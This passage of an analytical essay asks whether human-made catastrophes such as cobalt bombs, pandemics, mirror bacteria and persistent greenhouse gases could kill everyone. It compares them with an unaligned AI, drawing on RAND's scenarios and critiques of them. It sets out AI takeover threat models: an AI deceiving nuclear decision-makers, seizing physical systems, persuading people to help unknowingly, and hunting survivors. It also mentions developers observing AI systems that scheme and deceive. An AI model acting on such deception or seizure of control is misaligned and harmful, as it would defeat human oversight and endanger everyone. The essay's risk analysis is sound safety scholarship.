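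Real fallout is at least that uneven. Most atmospheric nuclear tests took place in the Northern Hemisphere, and about three quarters of their long-lived strontium fell there. Rain brings down much of the fallout, so dry and polar regions received far less than wet ones at middle latitudes.

Survivors could also reduce their exposure to the dust by scraping the topsoil off a village and its nearest fields and burying it, because most of the radiation at any spot comes from the ground within a few hundred feet. They would need to know about the danger and have some machinery, and many would fail. But unlike an optimiser, the dust would not adapt to their efforts, and after about 53 years only a thousandth of the radioactivity would remain.

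An attacker could try to overcome the unevenness by releasing much more dust, and in both hemispheres. If this took ten times as much dust and costs rose in proportion, Arnold's range would become $40 billion to $400 billion in 1950. The upper figure is more than total American output that year, but the equivalent sum today would be about a sixth of American output. So uneven fallout makes killing everyone much more expensive, but probably not impossible.

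There is no firm evidence that anyone has built a cobalt bomb. A Russian state newspaper speculated in 2015 that a planned nuclear torpedo would carry one, but even that weapon was meant to contaminate only stretches of an enemy's coast.

### Kahn's machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, asked why a state might want to be able to kill everyone. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine's reprint of part of his 1960 book, describes an imaginary device that costs perhaps $10 billion and is built only to destroy all human life. It sits deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets it off, and nobody can stop it.

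Kahn considered the machine a nearly ideal deterrent against attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered a strike would be certain to die along with the whole Soviet population. He then suggested that the United States could try to deter smaller offences too, by publishing a list of forbidden acts and programming the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets committed one. But the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine.

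Kahn argued against such devices. No deterrent is perfectly reliable, and if this one failed it would kill too many people, too automatically. Putting leaders in control of it would not help much, since no government would want to spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. Kahn thought most decision-makers would accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, rather than build one. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and order one, but to his surprise practically everyone rejected it.

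Kahn's main explanation was that the United States and the Soviet Union both had a great deal to lose. That's convincing for those two countries in 1960, but not for everyone. A regime on the point of defeat, like the one in Szilard's example, might have little left to lose, and a small group that wanted everyone dead would not care about deterrence. For now, such groups cannot afford anything like Kahn's machine, and the states with enough money do not want one. This has protected people well so far, but it depends on wealth and motives, which can change.

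### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union later built a system, usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand, that many people describe as a doomsday machine. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and run it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on. If it then detected nearby nuclear explosions and also lost contact with the staff, it would launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to nuclear missiles across the former Soviet Union. American intelligence watched a test in November 1984 but did not at first recognise what it was.

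Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Blair describes a small team that carried out certain mechanical procedures while the rest ran automatically. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that three officers were on duty when the system entered service in 1985. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 *Wired* article, describes one man in a bunker with the authority to launch. All three accounts include people in the system, whereas Kahn's machine had none.

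The more important difference is that Perimeter fires ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy, so it cannot kill more people than the same missiles would if a general launched them. It may affect how likely a nuclear war is, but not the chance that everyone dies in one.

Perimeter may even have made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the Wired article, in which two Soviet insiders explained that the system was meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who knew that the country could retaliate even after a successful enemy attack would feel less pressure to fire first on an uncertain warning. This would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Kahn's machine could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, but Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without other countries knowing about it.

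### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Szilard and Kahn were thinking about weapons that someone would have to build in order to kill everyone. In 1942, Teller feared that the first atomic bomb might do so by accident. The heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. That energy might then heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned.

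Bethe told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", Nautilus reports, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. But Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei react, so the scientists could not rule out ignition. They exploded the first bomb in July 1945, a year before Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote their full report on the question, LA-602.

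They compared the energy that the reactions would add to a patch of hot air with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The three found that the losses were always greater, even on extravagant assumptions about how easily nitrogen reacts. The margin was smallest at a temperature far beyond what any bomb then under consideration could reach, and even there the losses were 1.6 times the gains. In a passage that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, they add that even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not keep the reaction going, because a further effect would drain energy from the air.

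A popular story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one.

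The remaining danger was a mistake in the physics, and weapons scientists had made large ones. In 1954 the American test known as Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction. An error of that size in LA-602 would probably not have mattered, since the margin at realistic temperatures was much wider than 1.6. But nobody could know that without doing the calculation. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counts the first nuclear test as the first human-made existential risk, even though ignition was physically impossible, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

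The calculation for atmospheric ignition clearly showed that a physical limit prevents it. The cobalt bomb calculations were far more worrying, because they suggested that a large state could afford to kill almost everyone.

### Much larger arsenals

Killing everyone may not require exotic weapons. Carl Shulman, whose questions prompted Oman's estimate, points out that the world is much richer than when it had 70,000 nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States spent about a tenth of its national income on its military, roughly three times today's share. Shulman reckons that if the United States and China both spent a tenth of their national income on their militaries, and half of that on nuclear weapons, they could build millions of warheads in about a decade. The number could be larger if AI and robots greatly increased economic growth. A shortage of plutonium wouldn't prevent a big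 increase either. Bostrom reported in 2002 that the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained.

Shulman also asked Oman about arsenals a hundred times as large. Oman replied that they would make a difference, but that damage would grow more slowly than the number of weapons because there are only so many cities to burn. Oman thought that beyond a certain point, how much of the soot reached the Southern Hemisphere would matter more.

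This is a good argument about wars, because the warheads go mostly to the enemy's territory, where they soon start to hit places already destroyed. It is much weaker if someone spreads the weapons out to kill as many people as possible. A hundred times today's arsenal would be 1.2 million warheads. At 100 kilotons each, they could flatten about 40 million km², more than a quarter of the world's land, compared with 0.3% today. Their fallout could in principle cover all the land several times over. People in good shelters might still survive, because ordinary fallout fades much faster than cobalt, but distance from the targets would no longer protect anyone.

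Shulman doesn't expect this to happen. He puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause human extinction by 2100 below 0.1%. He worries more about a war in which countries also use engineered diseases and drone swarms that could hunt people in bunkers.

### Which reading of premise 1 survives

No human-caused disaster has killed everyone, but that is weak evidence that none could. The claim that present weapons would leave survivors holds up well, at least for nuclear ones. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, calls the American and Russian arsenals actual doomsday machines, but even he writes in *Omnicide* that they were not likely to kill every last human.

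Nobody has shown that people could never kill everyone, and Arnold's cost estimates and Shulman's arithmetic are both reasons to doubt that claim. Confident claims about the maximum death toll also have a poor record. Ellsberg recalls Teller telling him in 1982 that nuclear weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of humanity. The first papers on nuclear winter appeared a year later, and under the more pessimistic estimates of soot, famine alone would kill well over half of all people.

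It is not certain that people could kill everyone. Arnold doubted it, no one has designed a weapon that would certainly reach everybody, and the uneven spread of fallout is a physical obstacle. Other methods, such as releasing potent greenhouse gases, would have their own obstacles. But the claim that people cannot kill everyone is justified only for the weapons that exist now, and part of the protection against worse ones comes from the reluctance Kahn described. An AI that did not need people would have no reason to share that reluctance, though it would still have to deal with the uneven fallout.

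## Pandemics, natural and engineered

If any human-caused disaster could disprove premise 1, it is probably a pandemic. Unlike nuclear fallout, which thins out as it spreads, an infection multiplies in each person it reaches, and starting one doesn't require thousands of warheads.

### Why past epidemics left survivors

The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and 60% of Europe's people in about six years from 1347. The death rate varied widely, and some regions seem to have lost few people. The most common form of plague kills roughly half of untreated patients, so even a town where everyone fell ill would usually have had survivors. Europe's population recovered within about two centuries, even though plague kept returning for more than three.

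The Americas after 1492 are a much worse case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics of diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the Indigenous population. That is about 55 million people out of 60 million, and perhaps a tenth of everyone then alive. The victims had no immunity, and one new disease followed another for more than a century. War, forced labour and hunger also killed many and made the epidemics deadlier, so disease alone would probably have killed fewer. Some peoples disappeared altogether, but around six million people were left across the two continents, and many were immune to diseases they had survived.

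The 1918 influenza reached nearly every country and killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, or 17 million to 100 million people. American Samoa quarantined ships and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

A textbook formula helps to show why epidemics stop. Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for the number of people an average patient infects when nobody is immune. If everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people $s$ who never catch the disease is given by

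$$s = e^{-R_0(1-s)}$$

Some people escape because, late in an epidemic, most of the people a patient could infect have already had the disease. With an $R_0$ of 2, which is about right for the 1918 influenza, the formula predicts that 80% of people fall ill and 20% escape. But only about a third of the world's people are thought to have caught that influenza. The formula leaves out that some people had partial immunity from earlier influenza, many stayed away from crowds, and others lived in remote places.

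On its own, though, the formula is not very reassuring. With an $R_0$ of 15, roughly that of measles, only about 2,500 of today's 8.3 billion people would escape infection, fewer than a minimum viable population. Humanity would survive such a disease only through isolation or because some patients recovered.

If a disease infected everyone and only 1% recovered, tens of millions of people would still survive. Some natural infections kill nearly everyone who goes without treatment, but none has come close to infecting everyone. Deadly diseases tend to spread poorly because their victims die before they can infect many others, but HIV was an exception. Before there were drugs, it killed almost everyone it infected, but slowly enough to spread around the world.

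Isolation also still works, at least for a few years. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, kept covid-19 from spreading there until late 2022. It has about twice as many people as a minimum viable population, and nobody had designed its islands as a refuge.

Australia's campaign against rabbits is the closest thing to a test of deliberately using a disease against a whole species. In 1950 the government released the myxomatosis virus, which was new to the country's rabbits and at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. The population fell from roughly 600 million to 100 million within a few years. But milder strains soon became the most common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to spread them, and the surviving rabbits passed resistance on to their offspring. The population then partly recovered.

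According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. A fungus has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians over the last half-century. The fungus also lives on species that tolerate it, so it does not die out when its victims become rare. Plague has a similar reservoir in wild rodents, which helps explain why it kept coming back, but it was never lethal enough to kill everyone.

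ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work describing a plausible way it could happen. The disease would need to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. A pandemic is more plausible as a danger to the survivors of another disaster.

### People who wanted mass death

Unlike the Black Death, an engineered disease could be designed to do more harm, and it might combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. Estimates of the risk that such diseases pose to humanity's existence this century range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30. How much this matters for premise 1 depends partly on whether anyone would want to use such a disease.

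States have had large biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union secretly continued one after joining the treaty that bans such weapons. But states want to survive the wars they fight, and a disease that could kill everyone would eventually spread back to the country that released it. The reluctance Kahn found among decision-makers in 1960 should therefore apply here too.

Some small groups have not shared this reluctance. In 1972, Chicago police charged two students who had planned to kill humanity with bacteria and repopulate the world with a small group they selected. Two of their recruits had gone to the police before anyone was harmed.

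Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, got much further. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group aimed to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed more in Russia, and its wealth was estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Some of its followers were trained scientists. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, but none of its attempts is known to have killed anyone. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

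Aum was a rich, patient group with laboratories and science graduates, and it failed completely in its attempts to cause mass death by disease. Its failure is good evidence that the task was hard for outsiders in the early 1990s, but much weaker evidence about groups today. Aum tended to pick people for their loyalty rather than their experience, and its leader's whims disrupted its projects. A better-run group might not have made the same mistakes. The necessary knowledge and equipment have also become far easier to get. Since hardly any group has tried anything on this scale, Aum's failure can't rule out even a fairly high chance that the next group will succeed.

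Both groups intended their own members to survive. That offers little reassurance, because a group that released a very dangerous disease would have no reliable way to stop it from killing the last few thousand people. Motives also offer no protection against people who cause a catastrophe by accident.

### Mirror bacteria

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. One of their favourites was a mirror bacterium. John Glass, a biologist who attended, recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that everybody thought this was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Five years later, Glass and many of the others were warning that nobody should ever make a mirror bacterium.

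Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Mirror bacteria could exist only if people made them, because ordinary bacteria could never evolve into them. Evolution works in small steps, and this change would have to happen all at once.

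By itself, such a cell would work as well as an ordinary one. The danger comes from how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a receptor that fits a left-handed shape may not fit its mirror image, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit the right hand. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard of the idea, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps before antibody production. The cells that detect microbes and trigger the immune response also use receptors with a particular handedness, so the body might never start to respond.

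The bacteria's natural enemies might fail to control them for the same reason. Viruses kill enormous numbers of bacteria, but they reproduce only by using the machinery of the cells they infect, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read their genes. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group behind the warning, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was completely certain mirror bacteria would resist these viruses. Many of the tiny organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest mirror bacteria.

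In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues conclude that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants. They could not rule out that such bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". The 38 scientists included several who had once hoped to create mirror life, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

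Much of this is inference. There is experimental evidence that mirror proteins resist breakdown by immune cells and don't reliably trigger antibodies. But no one has observed how an immune system responds to a whole mirror cell, and testing that directly would require building one.

### Would anyone survive them?

Adamala and colleagues do not say that everyone would die. A disease that infected most species could still leave some people alive. As with the frogs, even a very destructive infection usually wipes out only some of the species it attacks. Medicine would also help a little. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization expects a few existing antibiotics that do not depend on handedness to work, and thinks scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines. Making and distributing them in time would be very hard, and protecting every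 affected species would probably be impossible.

In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass told Scientific American that he and his co-authors had found no adequate countermeasure. He meant one that could save the biosphere, but for Premise 1 it would be enough to protect a few thousand people with the right drugs, clean air and a safe food supply. Laboratories have kept colonies of mice free of all microbes for decades. It is unclear whether a community of people could live that way while growing its own food and making its own medicines, but some governments would certainly try.

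The greater difficulty is that they might have to keep it up forever. Soot from a nuclear war and dust from a cobalt bomb would fade within decades, but mirror bacteria would multiply, evolve and perhaps become a permanent part of the environment, so a refuge that lasted for 50 years would be no closer to safety. People and crops might gradually evolve some resistance, as the rabbits did, but nobody knows whether they could do so fast enough. Mirror bacteria are therefore an exception to the simplest version of Armstrong's contrast, in which human-caused disasters fade and an AI persists, although unlike an AI they would not plan or search for the last refuge.

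Kahn's observation that hardly anyone wants a doomsday machine is also less reassuring when applied to mirror bacteria, because people could make them with good intentions. The people who met in Virginia wanted new drugs and a better understanding of cells. Those aims would not have protected anybody if the group had gone ahead without asking an immunologist.

### What the critics reply

The biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the alarm is premature. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 building blocks. A cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, many of them not yet characterised, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu proposes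 treating the assembly of an ordinary cell as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and there would still be time to pass laws afterwards.

Zhu also doubts that the immune system would be so helpless. Bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than separate mirror proteins do. This is a good objection, and researchers can partly test it by studying how immune cells react to mirror sugars, without making anything alive. Adamala and colleagues also want such research.

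Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones. They would struggle to use much of the food around them, since most of it has the wrong handedness. He told Ornes that they were "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble feeding but think that having few predators might make up for it. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger.

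Both sides have interests in the outcome. Restrictions could affect Zhu's own research. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to study the danger, gets money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had looked into mirror life in its search for catastrophic biological risks. These interests don't make either side wrong, and some people who wrote the *Science* paper would have to stop their own projects under its proposals.

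Zhu's argument about timing is a strong argument against broad limits on research today, but it matters less for premise 1. If people could make a mirror bacterium in 2050, the claim that people could never kill everyone is already in doubt. Zhu accepts that some mirror organisms might be harmful and favours preventing the creation of dangerous ones. The main disagreement is over when to set limits and how early in the research they should apply.

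### What institutions have decided

No known research group is trying to build a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects in this direction, some as late as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) both put the ability to build one 10 to 30 years away.

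Ornes reports that by April 2026, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders had refused to pay for research that would lead to them. The WHO sees few benefits that would require a mirror organism, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns of a possible catastrophic threat to humanity and calls for a global forum to set red lines well before anyone can build such an organism.

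In Britain, experts at a roundtable summarised by the UK government (2025) wanted to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms, so that rules on organisms would not stop useful work on drugs. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, lists work towards mirror organisms among its examples of risky research. In the United States, the National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. The published proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record the participants' views without endorsing them.

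The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version could help manufacture drugs. Kate Adamala, the *Science* paper's lead author, would stop there because she thinks the remaining gap to a living cell would be fairly small. Zhu, who has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, thinks the gap is still very wide.

These decisions set a strong norm, but most are not legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans countries from making mirror bacteria as weapons, because it covers biological agents of any origin. It does not ban peaceful research, the most likely source of the first mirror cell. Still, scientists warned of the danger at least a decade before it could exist, and funders listened, which is a much better start than nuclear weapons had.

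### AI tools in human hands

Despite its money, Aum could not buy enough skill. AI systems that answer technical questions might now supply some of what it lacked. For the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) asked three models from 2024 for help with a test task relevant to biological weapons and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user. They also think safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can't learn from written instructions.

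However, there is some evidence that tacit knowledge still mattered in laboratory work a year later. In a trial by the research group Active Site in mid-2025, about 150 novices spent eight weeks on a set of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. In May 2025, Anthropic had already released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so a reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence of safety now.

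The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a government progress report published in July, warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots are giving more people access to the skills needed for high-risk research. Ministers plan to consider options for legislation on biological risks from AI. The same technologies also help defenders. The report describes a vaccine that a Cambridge team designed entirely with AI, and a hospital project that identifies severe respiratory infections in an average of seven hours instead of two to three days.

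Help of this kind could let more people do what experts can already do, which would make an attack more likely without making the worst possible attack deadlier. If one person in a million wanted everyone dead, there would be about 8,300 such people, and the rest of humanity would have been safe from them mainly because they lacked the means. AI could also help people create something that no expert can create today, which would make the worst possible attack deadlier. The British report mentions faster progress in mirror biology as a longer-term example. Estimates that a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away could turn out too long if AI does much of the research.

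This weakens the contrast between human-caused disasters and AI. By the time an AI could defeat humanity, some people would probably control AI tools that were nearly as capable. An AI could help a group like Aum kill people without being unaligned in the usual sense, because it would be faithfully doing what the group wanted.

Better tools would also help defenders, and it is unclear which side would gain more. Although an attacker needs only one success, defenders can prevent extinction by protecting a few thousand people somewhere, which should be achievable against most diseases given time to prepare. An unaligned AI that relied on disease, as in one of the scenarios RAND has studied, would have the same trouble reaching people on islands and in sealed shelters. Unlike Aum, it could watch where people survived and try something else.

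## RAND's attempt to describe an AI that kills everyone

In May 2025 three researchers at RAND, the institute where Kahn had worked, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It directly tests premise 3, the claim that an unaligned AI could reach or outlast every survivor. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, Lathrop and Moon. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they suspected humans are too numerous, widespread and adaptable for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might use.

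Concrete scenarios are rare in this debate, so the RAND team was at least trying to fill a gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who worry about a sudden loss of control discuss how to prevent it more than how it would unfold. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over how companies are developing AI, has admitted that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

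In principle, one good scenario could refute their hypothesis, but confirming it is very hard. The team might find no such scenario because none exists or because its three members failed to think of one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might well kill everyone is not enough.

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try, in effect granting premise 4 to test premise 3. The collapse of civilisation did not count unless everyone died. For each of three dangers that people often consider existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change), they worked out what it would take to kill everyone and what an AI would have to contribute.

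### Nuclear weapons and disease

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might break into the systems involved. ABC News reports that the team thought strict safeguards ruled this out "at present", but that the situation could change.

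For premise 3, what the weapons would do once launched matters more. Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive. That fits the evidence on a war between the United States and Russia, but RAND's scenario is harsher because the AI can choose targets to do the most harm. Vermeer argues that even burning the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

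The comparison with the asteroid is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kg survived that impact. A much smaller disaster could still be deadly to an animal of our size. Nuclear winter models and people's ability to fish and store food are better reasons to expect survivors. A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes today's arsenal, while an AI that controlled the world's factories could build the far larger one that Shulman describes.

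The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. But he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone infected, and AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would then need people or capable robots to reach them, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

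RAND's scenario may not be about AI takeover. ABC News notes that humans still oversee and carry out the attack in the report. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using very powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. RAND's scenario seems closer to the first, resembling an attack by Aum Shinrikyo with much better tools.

RAND also says that a capable attacker might use several methods together, in which case no single one would have to be so lethal. A weapon that could never kill eight billion people might be enough against the few another weapon had missed, so studying methods one at a time, as RAND did, makes humanity look safer than it is. But each additional method also requires the attacker to take over another system and gives people another chance to notice.

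### Gases that would heat the whole planet

The team did not consider ordinary global warming an extinction threat, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. They worried much more about some industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live.

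Of the three scenarios, only this one explains how people on remote islands would die. Distance from the fighting and a closed harbour would not protect them if everywhere were too hot to survive. Nor could survivors wait in a shelter for a decade until conditions improved. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

RAND's researchers add that it is unclear how AI would help to bring this about. If the gases would kill everyone, they would do so whoever released them. People can already produce them on an industrial scale, so in principle a rich state that wanted to end humanity could do so without AI. Near the end of the article, Vermeer remarks that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves, but uses the point mainly to recommend precautions. The same point is also evidence against the strongest form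 of premise 1, that people could never kill everyone.

The strongest scenario RAND found for an AI killing everyone, a gas that lasts for centuries, is also one of the strongest reasons to doubt that human-caused disasters must leave survivors. It is better evidence than the cobalt bomb because radioactive dust lands unevenly, while the gas would spread through both hemispheres within a few years and reach every region.

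People would still face large obstacles. Making this much gas would take an industry comparable to the world's plastics industry, whose suppliers and workers would have to keep quiet or not know what they were doing. Scientists are also good at noticing unusual gases. In the 2010s they detected that emissions of one banned industrial gas had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. RAND's scenario requires more than ten thousand times as much gas as that 13,000-tonne increase.

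If some of the gas did escape, other people could shut the factories and try to cool the planet, perhaps by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They would have to keep cooling it for a very long time, but a group like Aum could do little to stop them, especially once its own members were dying of the heat. An AI might be able to keep interfering. The gases would be equally destructive in either case, so the AI's advantage over human attackers here would be its persistence, as in Armstrong's original argument.

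The calculation needs independent checking. Several groups have modelled nuclear winter, but the claim about gases rests on the work of one small team. More detailed work would probably change the estimate of the amount required, up or down.

### The four capabilities

From the three scenarios, the authors drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing human extinction
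- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI would fail without all four capabilities. The last, the ability to survive without people, is necessary because the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. This argument is convincing for disease, where someone has to find the isolated communities, but less so for greenhouse gases, which would go on heating the planet even if the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's separate list of minimum requirements for the greenhouse gas scenario doesn't include the ability to survive without people. An AI that did not mind being destroyed might need only three of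 the four capabilities, and so might a group of people.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that can scheme and deceive. The list therefore offers little reassurance and is more useful as a set of warning signs, especially because at least the second and fourth depend on machinery and infrastructure that people can inspect.

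The first requirement is the most disputed. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be extremely hard to carry out. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe requires no explicit intention to harm humanity and could also come from failures within organisations or from competition to deploy AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise requires only competence, meaning the ability to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe, whatever the plans are for.

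Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of scenarios. Nobody would release hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas, or hunt down isolated communities during a pandemic, in the course of doing something else. Having chosen methods like these, RAND was almost bound to conclude that extinction requires intent. It did not test the scenario AISafety.info relies on, in which people die from the side effects of a superintelligence's industry. Such an AI might know that people would die and carry on because their deaths made no difference to its goal. If that is possible, an AI could kill everyone without the intent that comes first on RAND's list.

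### Control before killing

The best-known objection to the study came a month later from the Existential Risk Observatory, which Salon's *Otto Barten* describes as an Amsterdam-based non-profit that informs the public debate about human extinction. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that RAND judged each scenario by how easily it could kill everyone directly. People who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem hopeless, and then rule a population that is mostly still alive. Once an AI had such control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

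The Observatory's example is the Dutch surrender of May 1940. By its figures, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its population, an AI would have to kill about 1.1 million people, slightly fewer than die on the world's roads each year.

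This ratio leaves out the rest of the fighting. The German invasion killed more than 4,000 Dutch soldiers and civilians, which is closer to 0.05% of the population. The bombing also forced a surrender partly because a German army was already in the country. Even so, the share of people who died before the surrender was thousands of times smaller than the share who would have to die in any of RAND's scenarios.

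The occupiers' later attempt to murder every Jew in the Netherlands is more relevant to extinction. They controlled the country, and with population registers and the help of Dutch officials, they killed about three quarters of some 140,000 people. The Observatory is right that control makes mass killing much easier. But many of the survivors had gone into hiding, and the Allies ended the occupation after five years. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside army to stop it, so it would not face the same time limit.

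Unlimited time would help an AI only if it could kill survivors faster than their population grew. Suppose 830,000 people are left, in groups of 100, and the AI finds and kills one group a week. It would kill 5,200 people in a year, but the rest of the population, growing at 1% a year, would add about 8,300, so the search would never end. An AI with the world's factories could presumably search much faster, or might not need to search at all.

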